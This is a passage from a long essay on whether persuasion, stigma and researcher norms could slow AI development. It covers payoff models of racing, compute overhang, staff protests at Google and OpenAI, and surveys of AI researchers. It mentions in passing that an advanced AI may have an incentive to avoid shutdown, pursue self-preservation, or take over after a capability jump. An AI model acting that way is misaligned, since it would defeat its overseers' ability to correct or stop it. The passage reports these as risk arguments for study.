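This was partly because worried people had started the companies. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007 and later co-founded DeepMind. The press introduced OpenAI as a company meant to keep AI from destroying the world. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, and most of an early $580 million investment in Anthropic came from people convinced by its emphasis on safety.

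Alexander's main argument was that a shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies "most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders had second thoughts or their staff quit, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings about extinction irresponsible. He asked whether people would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044, and then added a third option, China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he admitted that a delay from 2030 to 2060 might change the answer, because thirty more years could transform safety research.

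Alexander also thought that people worried about AI had a lot to lose. AI companies funded their safety teams well and gave them access to the latest models. Safety research needed recruits from the rest of the AI field, where people might come to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He considered several kinds of regulation, but American rules would not bind China. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, some told him that somebody else was probably working on it.

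*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, offers another explanation, that both groups hoped for a technological utopia and thought advanced AI was the best tool for building it. They disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to make that AI safe. Most environmentalists, by contrast, do not want a future that runs on fossil fuels. If this explanation is right, a slowdown would have postponed something safety researchers longed for, and they might have died before it arrived.

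### Grace's case for trying

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gave the fullest answer to Alexander four months later, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She tentatively guessed that people should slow AI, but was not certain. She objected to what she saw as a double standard among the people around her. They had spent some fifteen years trying to design a safe and good superintelligence, yet when that proved hard, they dismissed slowing AI because it meant coordinating a lot of people.

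She thought many of them pictured either terrorism or an impossibly perfect world agreement, so she listed more ordinary options, few of which need a government to act first. Researchers can decline to advance AI and persuade funders and chipmakers to do the same. Campaigners can negotiate with people who disagree, pay them or criticise them in public. Companies can publish less, or decide in advance what would make them stop. Journals could verify a result without printing the details, much as in Szilard's scheme. Anyone can demonstrate the dangers, write fiction about them or help to stigmatise risky work. She expected broad disapproval to affect job choices, company policies and eventually national laws.

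Grace argued that valuable technologies can be held back, though people often told her otherwise. Her examples, partly inspired by Maas's collection, include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even when nobody opposes it. Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial disease killed roughly 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

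These cases show that economic incentives are weaker than many people assume. They are less useful as evidence that persuasion works, because regulators did much of the slowing. The penicillin case also lacked the race between several rich companies that exists in AI.

Grace also argued that people can coordinate without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because nobody wants to, and hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, even among people who find it more beautiful than modern clothes, because it would look odd. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who built it, declining to build it would be like declining to eat sand, and accurate information might be enough to stop everyone.

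One commenter on the essay found a weakness in this comparison. A company usually chooses whether to build a model 1 percent better than the last one, not whether to build a fatal machine, and building the slightly better model normally goes well and makes money. Nobody knows which step would be the fatal one. Even if 99 companies judged the next step too dangerous, a hundredth that disagreed could take it.

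### Is it an arms race?

Grace doubted that AI developers were in an arms race. In her simple model of an arms race, a side loses one unit by building weapons, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then added a risk that building AI would destroy everything, in which case each side would lose ten units. The table shows one side's expected payoff at three levels of risk.

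| What the two sides do | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| The rival builds alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

Building is the better choice whatever the rival does if there is no risk of disaster, and the worse choice if disaster is certain. At a 50 percent risk, each side does best by copying the other. If the chance of disaster is *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which falls below zero, the payoff when neither side builds, once *p* passes 45 percent. If the rival builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90 percent.

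Grace stressed that her numbers were invented and that extinction should count for more. If each side loses 100 units in a disaster, the lower boundary falls to about 8 percent. The upper boundary stays at 90 percent, because in her game a rival who builds has already created the danger. Fear of extinction therefore makes mutual restraint stable without any penalty, but it is a much weaker reason for a company to hold back alone.

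In a more elaborate model, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of its safety work also benefits the other side. Grace imagined an unaligned system with a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival puts everything into speed and is slightly more likely to spoil a good outcome. In the model, it is still better to put everything into safety and let the rival win. The shared safety work roughly halves the 14 percent chance of a bad result, which is worth more than an even chance of winning. Grace thought the model was flawed and that plausible changes to the numbers could reverse the result. She used it to show that racing is not obviously right even when the other side is racing.

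### Whom persuasion would have to reach

This argument depends on changing developers' minds, which Grace thought was possible. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent. Strangers, including a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago, often shared her worries. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence for this.

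The survey result may mean that many researchers are already convinced and only need help to act together, as Grace argued. But a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction and continues to advance AI has also shown that this belief alone does not stop her. She may continue because she fears a worse rival, earns a good salary or hopes for the benefits, and only the first reason would go away if everyone agreed to slow down.

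### Frowning on large training runs

Grace left open which work people should disapprove of. A more specific proposal targets very large training runs. Its premise is that developers can keep making models more capable by adding compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), perhaps until the models become dangerous. Under the proposal, AI researchers would disapprove of any group that scales up massively with little regard for safety. They would discourage newcomers from joining it, stop collaborating with it and withhold unpublished practical know-how.

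Supporters prefer a norm to a law because researchers can get around a written limit. If regulators capped the number of parameters, for example, a company might store each parameter more precisely or combine several small models. Fellow researchers would recognise such a trick more readily than a regulator.

Social pressure works only if the field is small and close-knit, its members know who is training what, and the offending company needs their help. A company that trains in secret with its own staff and money escapes most of the pressure. Critics of the proposal added that researchers are replaceable. One argued that if Google closed its AI laboratories, Meta would continue, and if Meta stopped, OpenAI or a Chinese company would continue.

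A defender replied that even if only 10 percent of researchers refused, companies would have fewer people to build the models. They guessed that perhaps 20 percent of researchers at the major companies would have to refuse to delay dangerous AI by five years. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, losing 20 percent of them makes the work take 1.25 times as long. A 20-year wait would then become 25 years, which matches the guess, but a four-year wait would become only five. The same refusal therefore delays dangerous AI by less time the closer it is, and by even less if AI systems can do the missing researchers' work.

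### Miller's moral backlash

At the end of May 2023, two months after an open letter called for a six-month pause, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that moral stigma could slow AI more than even the most draconian global regulation. He expected the public to do more to slow it than the AI profession would. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Miller thought forecasts of its arrival wrongly assumed that talent and money would keep flowing into the field.

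Miller expected the outrage to start with visible harms. Lawyers, accountants and programmers who lost their jobs would have the education and free time to organise. Sexual uses of AI would disgust Christian conservatives and feminists, and terrorists or stalkers would use AI to hurt people. Disapproval would then spread from the products to the people who made them. If the public came to see AI researchers as it sees arms dealers, their families and friends would shun them, and investors would avoid AI as many already avoid tobacco. AI researchers are used to prestige and have little experience of being hated, so he expected many to move to computer security or games.

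In the game between two companies, rivals' disapproval of each other disappears when both race, but public stigma can still apply to both. If an outraged public's condemnation hurts a company enough, it works like the legal penalty in that example.

This requires the public to stay angry for years and to blame researchers personally. It also requires researchers to care more about that anger than about their pay and their colleagues' respect. For comparison, Miller cited fields such as intelligence research and behaviour genetics. He wrote that decades of hostility had crushed them, but also that the people who remained had become thick-skinned and disagreeable. Stigma on AI might likewise drive out the researchers who worry about harming others and leave the work to those who don't.

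A commenter objected that, by Miller's reasoning, the internet and video games should have been banned for their sexual content, and that AI, unlike human cloning, brings rewards at every step. Miller answered that the great benefits of AGI were speculative, and that a stigmatised technology also loses its reputation for usefulness. He also treated the United States as the only significant developer of AGI, so American disapproval might be enough to slow it. That premise is hard to maintain now that, by 2026, US companies and policymakers were citing Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down.

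### Persuasion without law, and warnings that do not spread

In Grace's comparison with eating sand, correct information alone is enough to deter people. Another suggestion was to make advancing AI embarrassing. One of Grace's readers recalled proposing this in July 2021 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, who replied that human psychology does not work that way. The reader later disagreed, arguing that people find genetic engineering of humans distasteful in this society but could have found it exciting in another.

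Few writers argue for persuasion alone. Miller predicted that a backlash would produce some regulation but expected taboo to cause most of the delay. Grace thought that opinion might lead countries to pass similar laws without any central agreement. In her view, cultural change could precede law or replace it.

Slowing AI mainly through persuasion requires the warnings to spread. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, uses the term "anti-meme" for an idea that by its nature resists being known. A volunteer at the campaign group PauseAI later collected examples. People hear that humanity might have no chance of surviving, agree, and then carry on as if somebody will save the world at the last moment. Films about the end of the world nearly always include survivors. The volunteer also found that people mistake a proposal for a mutual slowdown for a proposal to stop alone, and object that China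 would race ahead, although under an agreement China would slow down too.

This claim is hard to test, and campaigners can use it as a flattering excuse for a weak argument. But an experiment could use its distinction between claims people think are false, which they openly reject, and anti-memes, which they agree with but don't act on. The median survey answer, combined with continued work on AI, fits the second pattern, though the pay and rivalry mentioned earlier could also explain it. By contrast, Miller's triggers, job losses and sexual scandals, are easy to picture, so they may spread much better as ideas than the danger that worried him and Grace most.

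### Does restraint bind the careful first?

Alexander's objection applies most strongly to methods that rely on conscience, because a national law also binds companies whose leaders feel no shame. But laws can also miss some developers. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah worried that public pressure would lead to limits on companies that say they are building AGI, which tend to have safety teams, while companies that claim to make only powerful tools might escape them. Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause in Western countries would send the least cautious researchers to laboratories elsewhere.

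How much this matters depends on what the delay achieves. Suppose a careless company is 10 percentage points more likely than a careful one to cause a disaster with the same technology. If shaming the careful company means that the careless one builds the technology first, four years later than the careful one would have, safety research has to reduce the risk by more than 2.5 points a year to offset the extra danger. With Alexander's alternative delay of thirty years, the figure falls to a third of a point. The worst case is therefore a campaign that removes the careful company and barely delays the others.

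Supporters of the norm against large training runs reply that companies depend on each other's discoveries, so a slowdown at DeepMind would slow its rivals too. Supporters would also withhold know-how and recruits from any company that pressed on. Grace replies that a careful company's lead helps little if the company can't make its system safe either. She also disputes who "we" are in such arguments. If safety researchers can't risk offending the companies, other people can speak up, and if the United States would slow down were it not for China, China is well placed to propose that both countries slow down.

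Alexander himself later argued that safety rules would not make the United States lose its lead. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he reasoned that the country has about ten times China's compute and that the rules would add at most 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. This answers the objection for cheap safety rules, but a deliberate slowdown would shrink the lead more.

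### The compute overhang

Another objection is that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Shah argued that slowing AI would allow unused compute and better algorithms to accumulate, making it easier for a misaligned system to take over later. Belrose made a similar argument about hardware, since pause proposals usually stop the training of larger models but not the improvement of chips. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years, and developers could use all of it for training as soon as the pause ends.

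Suppose usable compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and a two-year cap limits training runs but nothing else. When the cap ends, a company can do a run 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as large as its last one. Without the cap, it would have reached the same compute by then in smaller steps and could have examined the models in between.

The jump is smaller if the cap also discourages people from buying chips. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year during the two years, the first run afterwards is 2.25 times the capped size. Lifting the cap gradually also helps. If the permitted size rises fivefold a year from the end of the cap, while compute continues to grow 2.5-fold a year, the limit catches up with available compute after about two years and eight months. Belrose doubted that governments would manage a gradual exit, because the timing would become a partisan fight.

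A norm against large training runs creates an overhang because companies can still buy chips for other uses. Stigma on the scale that Miller described would create a smaller overhang because it would also reduce investment.

The danger of a 6.25-fold jump in compute is less clear. Belrose herself argued that capability grows slowly with compute, because each gain requires multiplying the compute again. If a model's error falls with the 0.05 power of compute, for example, 6.25 times the compute reduces the error by about 9 percent. That makes a sudden leap less likely, although a small reduction in error can make a large difference to what a model can do.

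Like other opponents of a slowdown, Belrose argued that safety researchers need powerful models to study. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She thought the theoretical work done before 2020, when no comparable model existed, had largely failed. This objection is weaker if the pause comes later. Grace had already noted that if people can delay AI for only a limited time, they might do better to save the delay until AI is more advanced.

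### Bad arguments that spread well

An early reader of Grace's essay later ranked it among the most important of its year and thought that slowing AI had become a much more common goal around the time it appeared. But the reader disliked the arguments that went on to attract the most support, which concerned lost jobs, damaged relationships, copyright and disinformation. The reader argued that anyone who accepts those as reasons to stop a technology would have to oppose a huge share of technological progress, which has done more than anything else for human success. The reader still thought alliances with people who hold such views were probably worthwhile, but found it hard to be in one without adopting its beliefs.

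In the essay, Grace replies that people can obstruct a technology with little understanding of it. Most people who dislike genetic engineering can't explain it, but their dislike has still slowed it. Badly designed regulation usually slows things down too. Supporters who misunderstand AI are therefore as useful as informed ones if the aim is a general slowdown.

They are less useful for stopping particular systems while allowing the rest. Another commenter argued that people worried about privacy will ask for privacy rules, not a limit on model size. A campaigner replied that some privacy groups would want to ban training on people's data, which would also slow large models. Both could be right about different groups. Supporters who joined over lost jobs have no reason to stay once governments compensate the unemployed, and they may oppose restarting AI work after researchers have made it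 safe.

### Carlsmith on capability restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, brought many of these arguments together in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He begins by arguing that developers will fail to make the next generation of systems safe if doing so takes longer than competition allows.

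Like Grace, Carlsmith thinks the prisoner's dilemma can make the situation look worse than it is. In his example, a country faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too. But if the rival holds back, the country should rush only if it values a world under its own control at more than 1.8 times a shared one (0.9 divided by 0.5, counting extinction as zero). A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush anyway, so the argument depends on what leaders believe.

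Carlsmith separates restraint that one developer can practise alone from restraint by several together. A company in the lead can use the extra time for safety work, or a company can drop out of the race. Neither requires anyone else's consent, and persuasion can produce both. But the first lasts only as long as the lead, and the second leaves the remaining companies as dangerous as before, so he wants collective restraint too. He is more optimistic about national regulation than about international agreement, though still pessimistic overall.

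Delay also means losing people whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Even if superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for the first few years but harder to sustain for decades. He also fears that a strict international regime would concentrate power, or that democracies would fall behind authoritarian states.

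Carlsmith worries more about algorithms than chips. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The same trend enlarges the overhang. Over a two-year cap, better algorithms would make each unit of compute eight times as effective, so a run with 6.25 times as much compute would be equivalent to one with 50 times as much using the old algorithms. However, he expects progress to slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

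Carlsmith sees persuasion mainly as a way to get governments to act. He calls political will the first and most central bottleneck and supports efforts to inform people around the world about the danger. But he disagrees with campaigners who would give up technical safety research and work only for a ban. He thinks governments could track chips well enough to hold a pause for at least a few years, but would need frightening surveillance to be confident that nobody was improving algorithms in secret. Colleagues are more likely than inspectors to notice such work, so a norm among researchers might be most useful against secret algorithmic research, which is the hardest thing for a treaty to control, as long as humans are still doing it.

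## What was learned about persuading AI researchers, 2018 to early 2026

A norm among researchers slows AI only if it changes what they do at work as well as what they tell pollsters. The best evidence about their conduct comes from AI staff who challenged their employers between 2018 and early 2026. The protests described here were about weapons, surveillance, a dismissed chief executive and the right to speak about risks. Staff didn't ask a company to slow down in any of them, but the protests give some idea of how much power staff had.

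### Google staff and Project Maven

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage, partly to improve targeting. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). That was roughly 5 percent of the parent company's 85,000 employees at the time. Kelleher (2018) counts dozens of resignations, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces 'Artificial Intelligence principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* counts only a dozen. On 1 June executives told staff that Google would not renew the contract, and a week later the company published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

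The protest changed what Google did, but less than the announcement implied. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on Maven until March 2019 and had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained the following spring, a senior vice president seemed to hedge on whether Google would cut ties with the project completely. Google also dropped out of the bidding for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, citing its new principles, but it lacked some of the government certifications required. Although the staff stopped their own company from doing the work, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

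The organisers probably didn't have to change many minds. The 524 machine-learning researchers surveyed in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) expressed little trust in national militaries. Maven was also a small part of Google's business, and an employee who opposed it could keep her job and her research, whereas a researcher who concluded that AI should slow down might have to give up her own project.

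### Belfield's explanation

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) tried to explain why protests like this one had worked. His first explanation was that AI researchers formed what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want similar policies. Governments and companies listened to them because the issues were new and technical and nobody had yet settled the terms of the debate.

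His second explanation was bargaining power, which depends on how much each side loses if they fail to agree. AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and companies struggled to replace them. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. In a small survey of British technology workers that Belfield cites, 16 percent of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

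Researchers have also put pressure on each other. In April 2018, 50 of them announced they would stop working with anyone at KAIST, a South Korean university, because of a research centre it had set up with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. This was an easy promise to make, and it is hard to know whether it changed any research.

Belfield chose his cases to illustrate activism, so they can't show how often it succeeds. He identified two things that could weaken it. Universities were training more AI researchers, which would reduce each one's bargaining power unless demand grew as quickly. A larger profession might also share fewer values, since its members would not all have attended the same small conferences for years. He expected companies to keep needing highly skilled people who were hard to replace.

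### A staff revolt in favour of the chief executive

OpenAI staff used the same power for a different purpose in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

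No earlier protest by AI staff had come close to that share of a workforce. The threat was credible because the signers said Microsoft had assured them all of jobs. They also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, later said that some staff feared retaliation if they didn't support him. The signatures may therefore overstate how many people wanted him back, as Kuran's theory predicts.

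The board had never publicly said that it dismissed Altman over safety, so the letter was not a vote on safety. Still, the episode makes it hard to argue that AI staff are powerless, since they forced out most of a board within a week. Their convictions, friendships and financial interests all favored doing so, whereas a request to slow down would put their financial interests in conflict with their convictions.

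Far fewer people signed when speaking out was risky. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report risks to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

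OpenAI had released former staff from such contracts the month before the letter, after a journalist revealed that they could lose their shares for criticising the company. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks. The letter may have contributed to the law, though legislators had other reasons too. The change its signers requested would help a norm work, because colleagues can't disapprove of conduct that a contract keeps secret.

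### Military uses in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon was trying to get Google and OpenAI to accept terms that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic would not let the government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reports that more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed a letter supporting these limits by the evening it was published. The signers argued that the Pentagon was dividing the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

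This applies Chwe's argument about common knowledge to companies. However, the signers were less than 0.1 percent of the staff at Google's parent company and about half a percent at OpenAI, and they had no say in the contracts. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, so his position was known too, but OpenAI still signed a deal that allowed all lawful uses. Staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Nobody can say how much staff and customers each contributed to this partial retreat.

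Google agreed to similar terms in April. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). By early May Google had not given way, and it told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The Maven protesters had won a pledge on weapons from Google in 2018, but the company removed it from its website in February 2025, less than seven years later.

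One reason for the difference was that fewer people protested. A thousand signers were about 0.5 percent of the parent company's workforce, a tenth of the share in 2018. Many employees didn't know about the deal, because Google had never clearly announced it internally. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. She also said that layoffs had weakened the staff, and that companies thought AI might be able to replace engineers. Belfield had worried about competition from newly trained researchers, but the competition the former employee described came partly from the AI that the staff were building.

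The consequences of refusing had also become more serious. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so Google no longer stood out by agreeing. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

In the game between two companies, such a penalty falls on the company that slows. Suppose a company loses *d* through disapproval if it races while its rival slows, and loses *c* through the government's penalty if it slows. Slowing is then better only if the chance that the rival slows is above (1 + *c*)/*d*. If *d* is 1.5, a government penalty of 0.5 raises this threshold from two-thirds to one, so slowing is never better. A norm of slower development would face this problem in any country whose government wanted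 its companies to race.

### Do arguments change researchers' minds?

In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates presented them with standard arguments about advanced AI, such as that a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and discussed their objections. Five to six months later, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

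These are the best available figures on the gap between what researchers believe and what they do. More than three people reported a lasting effect on their beliefs for every one who reported a new action, and the actions could have been small. The figures are probably too high, since people tend to be polite to someone who has listened to them for an hour, and there was no comparison group. Even so, about 14 researchers changing what they do is a lot for one interviewer in two months. Conversation may work better than reading, but it is hard to do with thousands of people.

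In a small follow-up, about 28 researchers rated eight written or recorded introductions to AI risk on how much they liked them, how far they agreed and how informative they were. They preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers, and their favourite was Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*. A talk by Carlsmith on the existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. Several researchers complained that the material was speculative or too philosophical and asked for empirical evidence. The study measured approval, however, and the arguments researchers like most may not be the ones that change their beliefs.

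For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and got 111 responses, about 10 percent. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", read one of four texts chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction or superhuman AI. Respondents' concern rose slightly after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

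This was the only one of these studies that assigned arguments at random, but it was too small to support many firm conclusions. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, comparing two texts would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but the study could still have missed a modest effect. Its results are still evidence against the idea that a single good essay will convert a sceptical researcher.

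Field also found that respondents who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was weak (−0.23 between knowing that term and thinking the risks overstated), and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

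### What researchers say they want

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a much larger survey, which Katja Grace's group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 responded. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent, the same as in 2016. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023.

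In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. That assumption removes the usual objection that someone else would race ahead. Even so, only 5 percent chose "much slower" and 30 percent "somewhat slower". Another 27 percent preferred the current speed, 23 percent "somewhat faster" and 16 percent "much faster".

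In 2023, 35 percent of AI researchers who published wanted a slower pace, and most of them wanted only a modest change. There was therefore no hidden majority for slowing down among these researchers, unlike in the example based on Kuran's theory. Campaigners would have had to change researchers' minds as well as help them act together.

Other answers show that researchers can accept much of the argument without acting on it. Grace and colleagues described to respondents the worry that an advanced AI system will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

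The response rate was about 15 percent. Based on that alone, the true share who wanted a slower pace could be anywhere between 5 and 90 percent, depending on what nonrespondents thought. That range is realistic only if opinion strongly influenced who took part, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to doubt this. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, the organisers paid respondents, and about 95 percent of those who answered a question reached the end. People who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent.

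In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the survey's organisers had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior people had ignored the survey email, as she had. Leaving out the ethics conferences probably affected the results, though it is unclear in which direction. Grace and colleagues, however, found that respondents' seniority made little difference to how likely they thought extremely bad outcomes were.

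The survey covered only people who had recently published, which is a more serious gap for anyone hoping to build a norm. Companies keep much of their most advanced work secret, so the survey may have missed many of the people whose conduct matters most. The opinions are also old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025.

Newer evidence is mixed. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, in what they believe is the largest such survey. They collected the answers in the summer of 2024, according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey. In response to an open question about what worried them most about AI, only 3 percent of respondents mentioned existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential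 threat of AI?* adds that the figure was similar in universities and industry, and that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. The response rate was about 4 percent, and the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys, according to AI Impacts.

The 3 percent and the median of 5 percent may both be right. Someone can think there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day. But people usually make sacrifices for what worries them most, so the 3 percent figure may be the better guide to how many would have given up work to slow AI.

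### Inside the companies, and in China

The newest evidence from inside the leading companies comes from interviews in August and September 2025. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to take part in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and interviewed the 25 who agreed, including seven at frontier AI companies and four who used to work at one. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees disagreed about fixed limits that would trigger a response from governments or developers, but almost all favoured more transparency.

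How freely researchers could speak depended on where they worked. Staff at the companies told Field and colleagues that their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement. In universities, someone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and one interviewee mentioned a fear of losing funding. Peer pressure is strong in both places. But it was the company staff, not the quiet academics, who were building the largest models, and they kept building them while talking freely about the danger. Frank discussion may even make it easier for employees to stay, because voicing their worries at work may feel like doing something about them.

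The largest gap in this evidence is on Chinese researchers. According to AI Impacts, people who took their first degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely as the average person to answer the 2023 survey, and those who responded estimated the danger as higher. That group includes people from India, Japan and elsewhere, and many of them now work in the West. Field and colleagues had mostly second-hand reports about researchers in China. A professor from China told them that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese AI companies cared about applications and making money.

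In an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm (Corvino and Li 2024, in *Survey*). Some Chinese scientists have warned publicly about the risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Yi Zeng signed the 2023 call for a pause, but MIRI campaigns for a halt to AI development and selected its examples to encourage one. The views of a few prominent signatories are weak evidence of what thousands of engineers at Chinese companies think. If most of those engineers doubt that superintelligence is near, a warning about it would not persuade them to slow down, though they would also have less reason to race towards it.

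### Did the warnings speed AI up?

Some people whom the warnings persuaded went on to build AI. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", crediting him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, in 2010 through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who feared advanced AI, was another early investor in DeepMind. In early 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May he wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that later came out in court, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google developed it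 first. They launched OpenAI that December. Belfield lists its creation among the achievements of activists for safe and ethical AI. Tallinn later led the first large funding round at Anthropic, an offshoot of OpenAI.

Warnings plausibly have this effect because a person has to believe that advanced AI is possible before believing that it is dangerous. Of the 30 researchers who told Gates that AGI would never arrive, nine also estimated in the same interview when it might. A listener who is persuaded that advanced AI is possible, but not that it is dangerous, has learned that a hugely powerful technology may be within reach. One who is persuaded of both may decide that careful people should build it first. Interviewees at the companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to work there.

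Safety research has had a similar side effect. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgments of their behaviour, partly because they wanted a safer way to specify goals. OpenAI later used this approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into the field.

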